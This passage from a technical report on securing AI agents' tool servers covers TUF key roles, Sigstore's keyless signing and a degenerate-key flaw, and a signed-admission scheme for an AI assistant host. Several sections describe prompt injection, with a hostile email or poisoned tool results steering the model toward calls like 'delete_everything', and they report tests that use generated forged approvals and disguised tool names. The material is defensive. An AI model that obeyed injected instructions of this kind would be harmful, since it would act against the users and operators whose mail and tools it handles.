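- The snapshot role signs the current version numbers of the targets list and of every delegated list.
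- The timestamp role signs a short-lived file that identifies the newest snapshot. An automated process renews this file constantly, so the key has to be online.

A client fetches the root file, then the timestamp, the snapshot, the targets list and finally the software. Every signed file has a version number and an expiry date, which stop three attacks that don't require a stolen key.

In a rollback attack, the attacker serves an old release that is properly signed but has a known security hole. The client rejects any file with a lower version number than one it has already seen. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps serving the same files to hide updates from the client. The client detects this when the timestamp expires, perhaps after a day. In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker combines genuine lists from different dates, such as this week's applications with last month's libraries.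 The snapshot prevents this because it records which versions belong together.

The rollback check compares new files with the last ones the client saw, so the client has to store them. The Rust TUF library tough keeps them in a directory on a persistent disk. A client that starts in a fresh container each time has no stored files to compare against, so an attacker can give it any earlier release whose signed files haven't expired.

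### What each stolen key is worth

To use a stolen key, a thief must also be able to answer clients' requests, for example by running a download mirror or diverting traffic. The table summarises Samuel and colleagues' analysis for such a thief, assuming the thief has stolen enough keys to meet each role's threshold.

| Roles compromised | Install malicious software | Freeze clients | Mix and match |
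|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until the snapshot, targets or root file expires | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root file expires | Yes |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root file expires | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The row for the targets role slightly understates the risk. Many repositories sign the snapshot and timestamp automatically whenever a new targets list arrives, so a thief who has the targets keys and can upload a list gets the other two signatures without stealing their keys. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that with this automation the targets role may have nearly full control over what clients install.

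The freeze column matters for revocation because a thief who can freeze a client can also keep it from learning that a key has been withdrawn. According to a public status page from Thomson Reuters (2026), the company's timestamp and snapshot files in June 2026 were due to expire within about nine days, but its root and targets files were valid for almost a year. A thief who controlled both online roles, timestamp and snapshot, could therefore have kept a client on an old targets file for almost a year. The page also shows that root and targets each needed only one signature, from the same person.

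### Replacing the root keys

The root role replaces any key by signing a new root file. If the root's own keys change, the new file needs signatures from a threshold of the old keys and a threshold of the new ones. In the specification's example, version 1 requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, so version 2 must be signed with at least two keys from version 1 and three from version 2. A key that appears in both versions counts towards both thresholds.

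A client that has version 1 of the root file looks for version 2, checks that it meets the signature thresholds set by both versions, saves it and then looks for version 3. It can't skip a version. It ignores the expiry dates of intermediate files, but the last one must still be valid. A laptop that has been offline through six key changes can therefore catch up, as long as the repository still publishes every old root file.

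This chain does not protect out-of-date clients from a thief who collects enough old keys. Suppose version 1 lists keys A, B and C with a threshold of two. A thief steals B, and the owners replace it in version 2. A year later they retire C, and the thief finds an old copy of that key. Up-to-date clients are safe, but a client still on version 1 will accept a forged version 2 signed with B and C. Owners should therefore destroy retired root keys, and developers should ship new copies of their software with a recent root file.

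If the owners lose so many keys that they can't reach the threshold, nobody can sign the next version of the root file. Clients keep updating until the current root file expires, then stop. The owners have to deliver a new root file another way, such as through a fresh installation.

Theft of a threshold of root keys is worse, because the thief can sign a new root file that lists only the thief's keys, and any client that accepts it will reject the owners' files from then on. If the owners still have their keys, the two sides race to reach each client first. The specification advises assuming that the attackers have installed malware and taken over the affected machines, and describes safe recovery as nearly impossible.

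*Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019), a design for managing keys without a central authority, addresses this race with "pre-rotation". The owner commits to the next key in advance but doesn't use it until it replaces the current one. A thief who copies the current key can sign ordinary messages but can't choose the key that replaces it. TUF gets some of this benefit by keeping its root keys offline and seldom using them, but anyone who steals enough of them can both sign with them and replace them.

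### How much a threshold helps

If a thief obtains each of *n* keys with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least *t* of them is

P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *t* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* keys from *n*. With *p* = 5% and a threshold of two out of three, this is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%.

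A higher threshold also makes it easier for the owners to lock themselves out. The last column below shows the probability that too few keys would remain, assuming the same 5% chance that the owners lose any given key.

| Signatures needed | Thief reaches the threshold | Owners can no longer sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
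| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Samuel and colleagues suggest that even a two-of-two signature threshold gives a small project some protection. That is reasonable for the targets role, because the root role can replace a lost key. For the root role, it nearly doubles the risk of a lockout compared with a single key, so two of three is a better minimum.

These figures assume that one theft doesn't make another more likely. Suppose the five keys of a three-of-five scheme are all on the same model of hardware token, and there is a 1% chance that someone finds a flaw that exposes every key. The risk becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 1.1%, nearly ten times the figure in the table. Most of that risk comes from the shared flaw, so adding more tokens of the same model would hardly reduce it.

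Giving several keys to one administrator weakens the scheme in a similar way. If one person keeps two of the five keys in the same drawer, and a thief has a 5% chance of opening it, the risk rises from 0.12% to 0.73%, exactly the same as in a scheme that requires two of three keys. If the drawer holds three keys, the risk is 5%, the same as with a single key.

The eight weak eMudhra keys were a failure of this kind because they all came from one faulty script. Samuel and colleagues recommend generating keys of different types with different software libraries and storing them on separate systems under different passwords.

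### Sigstore's new root of March 2024

Sigstore, a free service for signing software, uses TUF to send its trusted keys to clients. CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) describes the plan for its first root in 2021, in which five keyholders would create their keys on hardware tokens during a live stream. The keyholders came from different companies and regions, so they were unlikely to share an administrator.

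Other parts of the arrangement were less independent. A later Sigstore playbook required signatures from three of the five keyholders, whose keys were all on YubiKeys, a single brand of token. The same five keys signed for both the root and targets roles, so a thief who stole three tokens would have controlled both. The snapshot and timestamp keys were both in Google's cloud.

On 20 March 2024, Sigstore published a new root file that followed the latest TUF specification. Nobody had stolen a key, and Sigstore's announcement described no functional changes. But the file listed keys in a format that some clients couldn't read, including every version of Cosign, Sigstore's command-line tool, released before 31 August 2023. The announcement gave about a week's notice. Sigstore's developers knew that one client library lacked support, and they disabled its test until support arrived (Sigstore,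 2024).

Software builds began to fail within hours. In the thread *"Generate builder" and "Run sigstore/cosign-installer" steps failing*, users of SLSA, a project whose tools record how software was built, reported the problems. One team couldn't finish a release candidate. Another developer had built an old SLSA verifier into a program to check its updates, and the installed copies could no longer verify any update, including one with a newer verifier, which left them "effectively stranded". aqua, a tool installer that used the old Cosign, also broke, and its guidance to users covered settings that turn off signature checks.

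An old client can accept new keys through the chain of root files only if it supports their type. Replacing keys with others of the same type is therefore much easier than changing the type, and a project that waits for an emergency to change the type will cut many of its users off from updates. For comparison, ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) spreads a change of algorithm for the domain name system's root key over four years, from 2027 to 2030.

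Some clients also fetched new files too rarely. According to a bug report to Sigstore, one of its client libraries checked for changes only when its stored timestamp had expired, unless the user forced an update. Expiry is meant to be a last resort for when an attacker blocks updates, but this library used it to schedule routine checks. If Sigstore had withdrawn a key before the timestamp expired, the client would have kept trusting that key until then.

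### Docker gives up its TUF service

TUF also has users outside ordinary software distribution. Uptane adapts TUF's four roles for updates to cars. Petrov (2026) used a private TUF repository to send Sigstore's trust files to a company's own systems, because copying them by hand every time a key or service address changed would have been inconvenient.

Docker, which distributes container images, had less success with TUF. About ten years ago it introduced Docker Content Trust, an optional signature check built on TUF. By 2025 fewer than 0.05% of image downloads used it, and Docker is due to shut the service down on 8 December 2026.

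The retirement caused problems only for the few users who had turned the check on. Docker's client stored signing certificates and never refreshed them, and Docker admitted in its documentation that this made rotation impractical. When the oldest certificates for its official images began to expire on 8 August 2025, these users' downloads of those images started to fail. Docker's workaround was to turn the check off.

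Docker explained that newer tools store signatures next to the image and need no separate trust infrastructure. But Cosign, one of the replacements Docker recommends, still gets its trusted keys through TUF. Docker's experience is an argument against an optional signing service that almost nobody enables. It is less relevant to using TUF to distribute a small set of keys that a client always checks.

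### The four roles in a catalogue of agent tools

A company could publish its list of approved tool servers as a TUF repository. The settings below are illustrative, but they follow Samuel and colleagues' advice to require signatures from multiple keys for the root and targets roles and to make timestamp metadata expire quickly.

| Role | What it signs | Keys | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys and thresholds of all four roles | 3 of 5, offline | 1 year |
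| Targets | Each approved server's address, public key and tool-definition hashes | 2 of 3, offline | 30 days |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the catalogue and its delegated parts | 1, online | 1 day |
| Timestamp | The version and hash of the newest snapshot | 1, online | 1 hour |

Suppose the operator of the weather server reports a stolen key at 10:00. By 10:30 two people have signed a catalogue that omits the server, and the automated process has published it. Hosts that check every 15 minutes stop calling the server by 10:45. If an attacker blocks a host's updates, the host's last timestamp expires by 11:30, and a host that fails closed then refuses all calls.

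If the attacker has also stolen the timestamp key, the host can keep calling the weather server until the snapshot expires, up to a day later. If the attacker has the snapshot key too, the calls can continue until the catalogue expires, up to 30 days later. The company should therefore keep the two online keys on separate systems and sign the catalogue more often than its contents change.

The Update Framework (TUF) helps most when someone steals a signer's key. In schemes that list signers directly in a fixed trust root, the company has to change every host. With TUF, the root keyholders publish a new root file without the stolen key, and the hosts pick it up at their next check.

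Recovery can also be easier for agents than for ordinary software updates, because a host can refuse the next call to a remote server, whereas TUF can't uninstall malware from a machine. To know when to refuse, the host must compare each connection's key and tool list with the catalogue, because TUF by itself checks only the files that a client downloads. The advantage is smaller for a local server, whose code may already have done harm.

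Morphir, an open-source project with a TUF-based catalogue of developer tools, lets clients clear their cached lists but never the trusted root. Agent hosts could copy this rule. If someone replaces the first root, Morphir treats the result as a different catalogue, which the user must explicitly choose to trust.

A host that uses both a company catalogue and a public one also needs a rule, set in advance, for which to trust if both list a server with the same name, such as "payments". *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), a paper on packages for AI systems, points out that TUF assumes a single trusted repository and cannot establish which registry is responsible for a name.

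Catalogue size shouldn't be a problem. In a 2010 trial by Samuel and colleagues, more than 8,000 Python libraries each had their own delegated role, and the snapshot file was about 1.5 MB, or 460 kB compressed. A company with a few hundred tool servers would need a much smaller file.

### Signing sessions and offline hosts

A few people do the work of running TUF. Sigstore expects its keyholders to attend two or three signing events a year, to be available for unexpected ones, and to take their signing hardware on longer trips or warn the others. Someone also has to keep the automated signing process running. This is a modest amount of work for a company whose agents make payments. A team with five internal tools can probably do without TUF and change the keys on its own hosts instead.

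Missing an expiry date is more dangerous than the routine work, because every client stops updating at the same time. Starting to re-sign early reduces this risk. In an example from TUF-on-CI, software that runs signing events through GitHub, the root file lasts 91 days and re-signing begins 35 days before it expires, which leaves time to reach keyholders who are away.

Hosts without a regular connection are harder to accommodate. An agent on a ship might use only local tools and still lose access to all of them an hour after the satellite link fails. The specification lets the application decide how to respond, so the company could give such hosts a timestamp that lasts a week. A stolen server key could then keep working on those hosts for up to a week after it is withdrawn. As with out-of-date revocation lists, the company could allow the longer lifetime only for low-risk tools.

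All of these limits also depend on the host's clock. Samuel and colleagues warn that an attacker who can set the clock back can make expired files valid again. A host that has been offline should therefore get the time from a source it can authenticate before it checks any expiry date.

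## Sigstore, ten-minute certificates and the flaw disclosed in December 2026

The Update Framework (TUF) limits the damage when someone steals a signing key. Sigstore, which uses TUF for its own keys, tries to leave its users with no key worth stealing. A developer logs in, signs with a temporary key and discards it within minutes. This approach, called keyless signing, depends on trustworthy evidence of when the developer signed. On 3 December 2026 the security company Chainguard disclosed a flaw that let an attacker reuse that evidence.

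### From login to log

When the operator of the weather server releases a version that users run on their own computers, it can sign the release in five steps, which follow Sigstore's *Threat Model*:

1. A signing program such as Cosign generates a new key pair in memory.
2. The operator logs in to an account at an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, which returns a login token, a signed statement of who has logged in.
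3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's CA. Fulcio verifies the token, records the certificate in a public log and issues it. The certificate binds the account's name to the key for about ten minutes.
4. The program signs the release and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signatures. Rekor returns a signed receipt that includes the time.
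5. The program discards the private key, which it never wrote to disk.

An automated build system can do the same without a person. On GitHub Actions, for example, the token identifies the build workflow instead of a user.

The host's policy then names an account instead of a key. For example, it might accept this server's releases only if a particular Google account signed them. *Security Model*, a document that ships with Fulcio, contrasts this with long-lived certificates, whose owners must protect a private key for years and re-sign every release before the certificate expires. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026), a study of five such systems, describes the same shift from keys that developers manage to short-lived credentials from outside services.

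### Checking a signature six months later

Say the operator signs a release at 10:02 on 3 March with a certificate that expires at 10:10, and a host downloads the release on 9 September. The certificate has been expired for six months by then, so the host has to verify that the signature existed before the certificate expired, rather than check the expiry date against today's.

That evidence has to come from a third party, because anyone with the signing key can write any date. It can come from Rekor's receipt or from a timestamp authority, a service that signs a statement of when it received certain data. Sigstore's *Spec* describes a client that has the signature timestamped and a verifier that checks whether that time falls within the certificate's validity period.

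A timestamp shows that the signature existed by a certain time, though the signer may have made it earlier. If *s* is the moment of signing and *t* is the recorded time, then *s* ≤ *t*. The host accepts the signature only if

certificate's start ≤ *t* ≤ certificate's expiry

If someone copies the one-time key at noon, any signature they make with it gets a time *t* later than noon, and the host rejects it because the certificate expired at 10:10.

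A website's certificate must be valid each time a browser connects, so its expiry ends a thief's use of the key. A Sigstore certificate's expiry only prevents new signatures, so malware that a thief signs during the certificate's ten minutes will still pass the signature check years later. Hosts therefore also need a list of bad releases to refuse.

### Revocation dates and backdated signatures

Long-lived keys need the same evidence of time. Suppose a signer discovers on 20 June that a thief copied its key on 1 June. It wants hosts to keep accepting the 400 approvals it signed before the theft. If the signer writes the only date on an approval, the thief can date a forgery 15 May, and hosts can't distinguish it from the genuine approvals. The signer then has to withdraw all 400 and sign them again with a new key.

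Timestamps from a separate service avoid this, as they did when Chrome set its cut-off for Entrust. Hosts can refuse everything stamped from 1 June onwards and keep the rest. Sigstore handles its own keys this way. Its TUF files can mark a key as compromised from a certain time, so hosts still accept legitimate signatures from before then.

This fails if the signer dates the theft too late, or if the attacker controls the timestamps. Sigstore warns that an attacker who takes over Rekor can make signatures from expired certificates appear to have been made during the certificates' ten-minute lifetime. If the attacker also controls the programs that monitor Rekor, signers may have to sign everything again because nobody can trust the earlier timestamps.

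Recent timestamps are easier to fake than old ones because Rekor, like a CT log, is append-only, so outsiders can detect a change to an old entry. Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that Rekor's operator could forge times much more easily over short periods. A host can reduce this risk by requiring timestamps from two independent services.

### Earlier mistakes in the time check

Comparing a timestamp with a certificate's validity is simple, but developers of Sigstore's libraries have made several mistakes with it:

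- The JavaScript library, sigstore-js, could rely on a log time that nobody had signed, according to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48816*. An attacker who supplied the signature file could choose the time.
- The Python library had a similar flaw after version 2.0.0, which its developers fixed in 3.6.0 (OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1923*).
- Version 2.0.0 of the Java library dropped the comparison altogether. Debian's *CVE-2026-48791* adds that Sigstore's test for this check was itself faulty. Version 2.1.0 restored the comparison.
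- The Go library didn't compare signing times with the validity period of long-lived keys that users manage themselves. Version 1.2.1 fixed this, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026).
- Cosign, up to version 3.0.4, could accept an issuing certificate that had already expired, although OSV's *BIT-cosign-2026-24122* found no effect on users of Sigstore's public service.

OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities, rates the Python and Go flaws as low severity. A thief had to copy a one-time key from the signer's machine during the short time it existed to exploit the Java flaw. The flaw that Chainguard found in November didn't require a copied key.

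### One signature for every message

Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* reports that Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key, one that makes a single fixed signature valid for every message. The key was of a common type called Ed25519. An Ed25519 public key is a point *A* on a curve, and a signature consists of a point *R* and a number *S*. The verifier hashes the message together with *R* and *A* to get a number *h*, then checks that

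*S* · *B* = *R* + *h* · *A*

where *B* is a fixed point that everyone uses. The message affects this equation only through *h*. One point on the curve, called the identity, behaves like zero, so multiplying it by any number gives the same point again. If *A* is the identity, the last term vanishes and the equation becomes *S* · *B* = *R*. The message no longer matters.

An honest signer would never choose such a key, because anyone could forge their signatures. But an attacker who has stolen someone's login token could get a certificate for the degenerate key in the victim's name, then get a timestamp for the fixed signature before the certificate expires ten minutes later. Because the timestamp covers the signature and not the release, and the signature never changes, the attacker could attach the same certificate, signature and timestamp to new malware years later. A verifier would accept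 the malware as signed by the victim while the certificate was valid.

One stolen token therefore let the attacker sign indefinitely. Discarding the one-time key did not protect against this, because the attack needed no secret key. Changing the victim's password afterwards would not have helped either. The remedy would normally be to revoke the certificate, but Fulcio's designers had relied on expiry to avoid needing revocation.

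Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November 2026, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for Go, Rust and Python the same day. The public advisory, GHSA-2j42-fv92-333f, followed on 3 December under Fulcio's name. Chainguard lists Cosign, sigstore-go, sigstore-rust and sigstore-python as verifiers that depend on this kind of time evidence.

Users had 11 days to install the fixes before the details became public. Refusing the degenerate key at Fulcio stops new certificates of this kind, but an old verifier could still accept one issued before the fix. Any program with an old copy of the library built in needs a new build, as Go programs did after the eMudhra compromise.

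Chainguard found the flaw with an AI scanning product it sells, so it has an interest in making the discovery look important. But the equation supports its central claim about the key, and the same-day fix suggests the maintainers took the report seriously. Fulcio must log every certificate it issues, so investigators can check whether anyone used the flaw by searching the public log for the degenerate key.

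Chainguard is too lenient on the key handling when it argues that neither that nor the timestamp design was broken on its own. A CA has little reason to certify a key that makes every message verify, and it can easily test for one. eMudhra and Sectigo likewise failed to test the weak keys they certified.

Fulcio's operators can also limit which key types it accepts. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes a setting for this. A private deployment could use it to exclude Ed25519 and so refuse the degenerate key. Supporting several key types makes it easier to move away from a broken one, but each type adds code that may contain mistakes.

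### What a thief can steal instead

Aikido's *Stolen HashiCorp release keys put Terraform and Vault users at risk* describes stolen build credentials that could have let an attacker sign and publish releases of widely used infrastructure software until HashiCorp rotated the credentials. Sigstore's keyless signing removes the danger of someone copying a long-lived release key, but an attacker who controls the build system can still make it sign releases.

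The table gives the consequences of each theft or takeover. Most of it follows Sigstore's threat model.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | How the owners recover |
|---|---|---|
| A one-time key | Sign as that account until the certificate expires | Wait up to ten minutes, then refuse any bad releases |
| An account | Sign anything that hosts trust that account to sign | Regain the account through the identity provider |
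| An identity provider | Sign as any account at that provider | Stop trusting the provider until it is secure |
| Fulcio | Sign as any account at any provider | Replace Fulcio's key through TUF |
| Rekor | Make late signatures appear timely, and hide valid ones | Replace Rekor's key through TUF and check old entries |
| Sigstore's root keys | Replace all of the services above | Sigstore can't recover without regaining the root |

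Account theft is the most likely of these for most signers, and Sigstore says its system doesn't handle it. Sigstore recommends two-factor authentication, such as a password plus a hardware token, but the login token Fulcio receives doesn't show whether the account uses it. Account owners also have to watch the logs for signatures they didn't make. Sigstore provides a free monitoring program, but a theft can go unnoticed if nobody runs it.

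Build systems are equally attractive to attackers. Many package registries now offer trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts a short-lived token from a build workflow instead of a password or permanent upload token. PyPI's *Security model* warns that trusted publishing is no substitute for limiting who can start the workflow. When attackers compromised the Python package Ultralytics in December 2024, the first malicious releases came from the project's real workflow and had valid Sigstore signatures.

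The name of an account or repository can also change hands. Zorz (October 2026) reported in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that anyone who claimed an abandoned GitHub repository name could publish to more than 1,500 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. npm had tied permission to publish to the repository's name instead of its permanent ID number, so an attacker didn't need to steal a key or token.

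Long-lived secrets also remain elsewhere. The same month, attackers used a leaked master key for LiteLLM, a gateway to language models, to steal GitHub tokens and publish a malicious release, according to The Hacker News (*Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens*, 2026).

### Where agent hosts can find Sigstore signatures

Local tool servers often come from general package registries, and those are where Sigstore is best established. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, surveyed what the registries sign. Several of them carry attestations, signed statements about where a package came from. The table shows three examples:

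| Registry | Sigstore support | What the attestation records |
|---|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | Since April 2023; automatic with trusted publishing since July 2025 | Source repository, commit and build workflow, plus a separate record of publication |
| PyPI (Python) | Generally available since November 2024 | Which trusted publisher uploaded the file |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | Server support since November 2024; automatic signing merged in April 2026 for some builds | A Sigstore record attached to the package version |

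A registry can store these attestations without a host checking them. A host that runs an npm or PyPI tool server should therefore check each package's attestation against the account or workflow it expects, and refuse any package that has none. At Ultralytics, attackers used a leaked upload token to publish a later batch of malicious releases, which had no attestations. A host that required attestations would have refused that batch, but not the first one.

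As Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing is for the bad days*, a stored hash shows that a package hasn't changed since the developer recorded the hash, but not that it was the right package to begin with.

There is no good evidence that any directory of agent tools or skills (packaged instructions and code that an agent can load) verifies Sigstore signatures before a host runs what the directory lists. A company that relies on such a directory should ask its operator who verifies the signatures and against which identities.

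### Signing approvals with an account

An agent scheme could use Sigstore for its approvals as well as for software. The trust root would then list the accounts that may approve tool servers, and a signer would log in to approve each one. The signer would not have to protect a key for years, but an attacker with a stolen login could approve many hostile servers in ten minutes.

Each approval should therefore have its own expiry date, perhaps 30 days after its timestamp. Otherwise an approval forged during the certificate's ten-minute lifetime would stay valid indefinitely, because the certificate's expiry doesn't affect it. Hosts also need a way to learn that a signer has withdrawn an approval before it expires.

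Requiring two accounts to sign each approval would stop a thief who had only one login. The accounts should belong to different people and use different identity providers, since an attacker who took over a shared provider could sign as both. TAP 18, a proposal for TUF, would let a TUF repository name Sigstore identities as its signers. A company could use these identities to sign its catalogue of approved servers and keep the root keys offline. It could then use the root keys to remove a stolen account without logging in to the identity provider that had failed.

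## Attested Tool-Server Admission and its fixed trust root

Unlike Sigstore, which replaces long-lived signing keys with account logins, Attested Tool-Server Admission keeps long-lived keys and fixes the list of them when the host starts. Metere developed it for Enclawed, a hardened version of the open-source AI assistant OpenClaw, so that its agent could use Google's tool servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Connecting to these servers normally would have given the model every tool they offered, possibly including one that deletes a whole mailbox.

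The design adds two checks on the host and changes none of MCP's messages. The host verifies a signed approval of the server and compares each tool the model requests with the operator's list of allowed tools.

### What a signer vouches for

A tool server publishes its approval, which Metere calls a clearance assertion, as a small file at a fixed path on its own domain. The file has these fields:

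- `v` is the version of the format, currently 1.
- `id`, `publisher` and `version` identify the server, its operator and the release.
- `clearance` is the sensitivity level that the server may handle.
- `capabilities` must include `mcp-server`, so that nobody can pass off another kind of signed file as an approval.
- `signerKeyId` names the key that signed the file.
- `netAllowedHosts`, which is optional, lists the web addresses where the assertion is valid.
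- `verification`, also optional, records how far the producer has verified the server.
- `signature` covers all the other fields.

The file contains no date of issue, no expiry date and no public key for the server. All three omissions matter after a theft.

The default sensitivity levels, from lowest to highest, are PUBLIC, INTERNAL, CONFIDENTIAL, RESTRICTED, RESTRICTED-PLUS and SCI, a US government label for intelligence material. A hospital or bank can substitute its own levels. For each signer, the trust root holds a public key and a list of the levels the signer may vouch for. The development version comes with two signers approved up to INTERNAL and one approved up to RESTRICTED-PLUS, and companies are expected to replace all three with their own signers.

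Attested Tool-Server Admission limits each signer by sensitivity level but not by server name, so a signer approved for INTERNAL can vouch for any server at that level. Browsers set no such limit on DigiNotar, which could sign for Google as well as for Dutch town halls.

### Eight checks and a list of tools

Before it uses a server, the host fetches the file and goes through these checks in order, stopping at the first failure:

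1. The file is well formed, and `capabilities` includes `mcp-server`.
2. The file has a signature and names a signer.
3. The trust root contains that signer.
4. The signer's key has not expired, if the trust root gives it an expiry date.
5. The trust root lets this signer vouch for the stated level.
6. The signature matches the contents.
7. The stated level is at least as high as the host requires.
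8. If the file lists web addresses, the server's address is among them.

A server that passes still can't receive calls unless it is on the host's own list. Each entry gives the server's address, the clearance level it needs and the tools that the agent may use. When the model requests a tool, the host finds the server's entry, repeats the clearance check and looks for the tool's exact name in the entry. If it isn't there, the host refuses the call before sending anything over the network.

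The list holds tool names, not definitions, so a call still goes through if a server keeps the name `search_threads` but changes the tool's description or parameters. Metere leaves such changes to a separate monitoring program.

### How the agent reaches Gmail

Google doesn't publish a clearance assertion, so Enclawed uses a bridge, an extension on the host with its own signed manifest. The bridge registers Gmail's address at the INTERNAL level and allows tools such as `list_labels`, `search_threads` and `create_draft`. Such a bridge may set `skipClearancePreflight` to skip the eight checks, but the host still logs the connection and enforces the tool list. If a hostile email causes the model to request `delete_everything`, the host blocks the call even if Google's server offers that tool.

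On this path, the signature attests only to the bridge. The host recognises Gmail by its address and TLS certificate alone. That is reasonable for Google, but Metere acknowledges that public tool servers in general don't yet publish assertions. For those servers, the host relies mostly on its own list.

### Two modes and a lock

Metere's *enclawed* (2026), an earlier paper on the host software, describes two modes. The operator chooses one through a setting that the host reads at startup and keeps until it stops. In enforcing mode, the host refuses to connect to a server that fails a check. In open mode, which is the default, the host issues a warning and may connect anyway. The software never reports a failed check as a success, so a developer can still refuse the connection. But a company that expects refusals and forgets to change the setting will get only warnings.

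The enforcing mode also locks the trust root. In an earlier version, code running inside the host could call `setTrustRoot()` after startup and substitute an attacker's signers. Metere found this during testing and added the lock. The host now loads its signers, locks the list, and raises an error if anything later tries to replace or reset it. In open mode, the list can still be changed.

### What 41,403 refusals tested

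Metere reports that all 48 automated tests of the design and its Google bridge passed. The tests included 31 disguised tool names and 12 invalid assertions. Metere then used a small language model, Llama 3.2, to generate 14,378 distinct forged assertions and 27,025 distinct tool names that were not on the allowed list. The names used tricks such as extra spaces, lookalike letters and chained commands (`list_labels; delete_everything`). The host refused all of the generated names and assertions. In a separate test on Google's live Gmail server, the host allowed a tool that was on the list and blocked one that wasn't.

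The large number of tests adds little. The host rejects any name that isn't an exact match, so the 27,025th wrong name tests almost the same thing as the first. The forgeries failed because the model had no signer's private key. Metere makes much the same point, noting that a stronger model would only produce more inventive attempts, which would still be refused. The smaller set of tests was more useful because it exposed a weakness in how an earlier version tied assertions to web addresses.

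None of these results apply to key compromise, because the threat model assumes that the attacker has no trusted private key. Metere also supplies a set of examples that every conforming host must judge correctly, which can be used to test that case. The first is a valid assertion signed by a trusted key, which the host must accept. A thief with a copy of that key can produce the same kind of assertion, so a conforming host must accept the forgery too.

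### Stealing a signer's key on paper

Suppose a company's trust root lists a signer approved up to the INTERNAL level, and a thief copies that signer's private key. The thief sets up a tool server on a new domain, writes an assertion at that level, adds the domain to `netAllowedHosts` and signs the file.

The first two checks pass because the thief filled in the fields correctly. The third passes because the trust root still lists the signer, and the fourth passes unless the key has expired. The fifth passes at INTERNAL, though it would have failed at RESTRICTED. The signature is genuine, the level is high enough for any use that requires INTERNAL or less, and the address matches.

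The host therefore accepts the assertion, but the agent still can't call the server because it isn't on the company's list. A thief who steals a signer's key can do less here than in a scheme where a valid approval is enough, but still has a few ways to get further.

The thief could get the company to list the server. An administrator deciding whether to add it would probably check for a valid signature from a trusted signer, which the thief has. If the company adds approved servers automatically, the thief doesn't need to persuade anyone.

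Taking over the address of a server that is already on the list would also work, but the thief doesn't need the signer's key for that. The real assertion is a file that the server hands out, and it doesn't name the server's public key, so an impostor with a valid TLS certificate for the address can serve a copy. (The eMudhra keys could have supplied such a certificate.)

A key thief could do the most damage with a hostile bridge. According to Metere, the host checks extensions against the same kind of signer list, and the two papers describe one trust root for both. A thief who can get a file onto the machine, perhaps through a package update, could sign a bridge that registers the thief's server, allows all its tools and skips the eight checks. The signed fields don't include a hash of the extension's code either, so an attacker who can already replace files on the machine may not need to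 steal a key. The trust root currently limits signers only by level, so using separate keys for extensions and servers would help only if it also recorded which key may sign what.

### Which limits still hold

The clearance limit confines the damage from a stolen low-level key but does little if a high-level key is stolen, because the seventh check accepts any level above the one required. A thief with the RESTRICTED-PLUS key can approve servers at that level and every level below it. A company should therefore approve everyday servers with low-level keys and keep the high-level key offline. The limit also depends on accurate labels. Metere's example labels Gmail INTERNAL, although a mailbox may contain almost anything.

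If the thief gets control of a listed server, the tool list still blocks tool names that aren't on it, but the thief can fill the results of `search_threads` with instructions for the model. The list also doesn't limit what the thief does elsewhere with the agent's access token, so the token's permissions should be as narrow as possible.

Tying an assertion to web addresses stops someone without a key from copying a genuine assertion to another domain, so signers should always do it. It doesn't stop someone who has stolen a signer's key, because the thief fills in the address field. To limit what a stolen key can do, the company would have to put the permitted addresses in the trust root, where the thief can't edit them.

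Key expiry is the most useful of the four. The host checks the expiry date whenever it verifies an assertion, so an expired key stops working even in a locked host that nobody has restarted. If keys last 90 days, a thief who steals one at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average. However, the expiry date is optional, and when a key expires, every legitimate server approved with it loses its approval the same day. Expiry also doesn't promptly stop a bridge like the one for Gmail, because the host checks extensions only at startup.

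### Removing a key from a locked root

The lock on the trust root blocks every change, including the removal of a stolen key, so the operator has to edit the stored list of signers and restart each host. Metere leaves each company to distribute that list, so how quickly it can remove a stolen key depends on tools that the design doesn't supply.

Ten hosts in a data centre may stop trusting a stolen key within minutes of the company removing it from the list of trusted keys, but laptops take longer. If staff restart the software once a week, at times spread evenly over the week, half the laptops will still trust the key after three and a half days, and the last will drop it after seven. A company with many laptops therefore needs a way to force a restart, and should test it before a theft.

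Replacing the key is harder than removing it because each server's file can hold only one signature. In a planned change, the company adds the new key and restarts every host. The servers then switch to newly signed files, and the company removes the old key and restarts every host again. After a theft, there is no time for two rounds of restarts. If the company swaps the keys in one round, the restarted hosts reject files with the old signature and the others reject files with the new one, so some calls fail until every host and server has switched.

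A spare key avoids most of this, as it did for websites that used pinning. The company lists the spare in the trust root from the start and keeps its private half offline. After a theft, the servers switch immediately to files signed with the spare, which every host already accepts, and each host drops the stolen key when it restarts.

All the signer's assertions need new signatures, including those from before the theft. Chrome could keep accepting older Entrust certificates because independent logs had dated them, but these assertions have no dates. The signer also can't replace one assertion with another. If the signer lowers a server from RESTRICTED to INTERNAL, the server can keep publishing the old file, and hosts will accept it because they don't check for a newer version. Each company can correct its own list of servers, but the signer can't do that for them.

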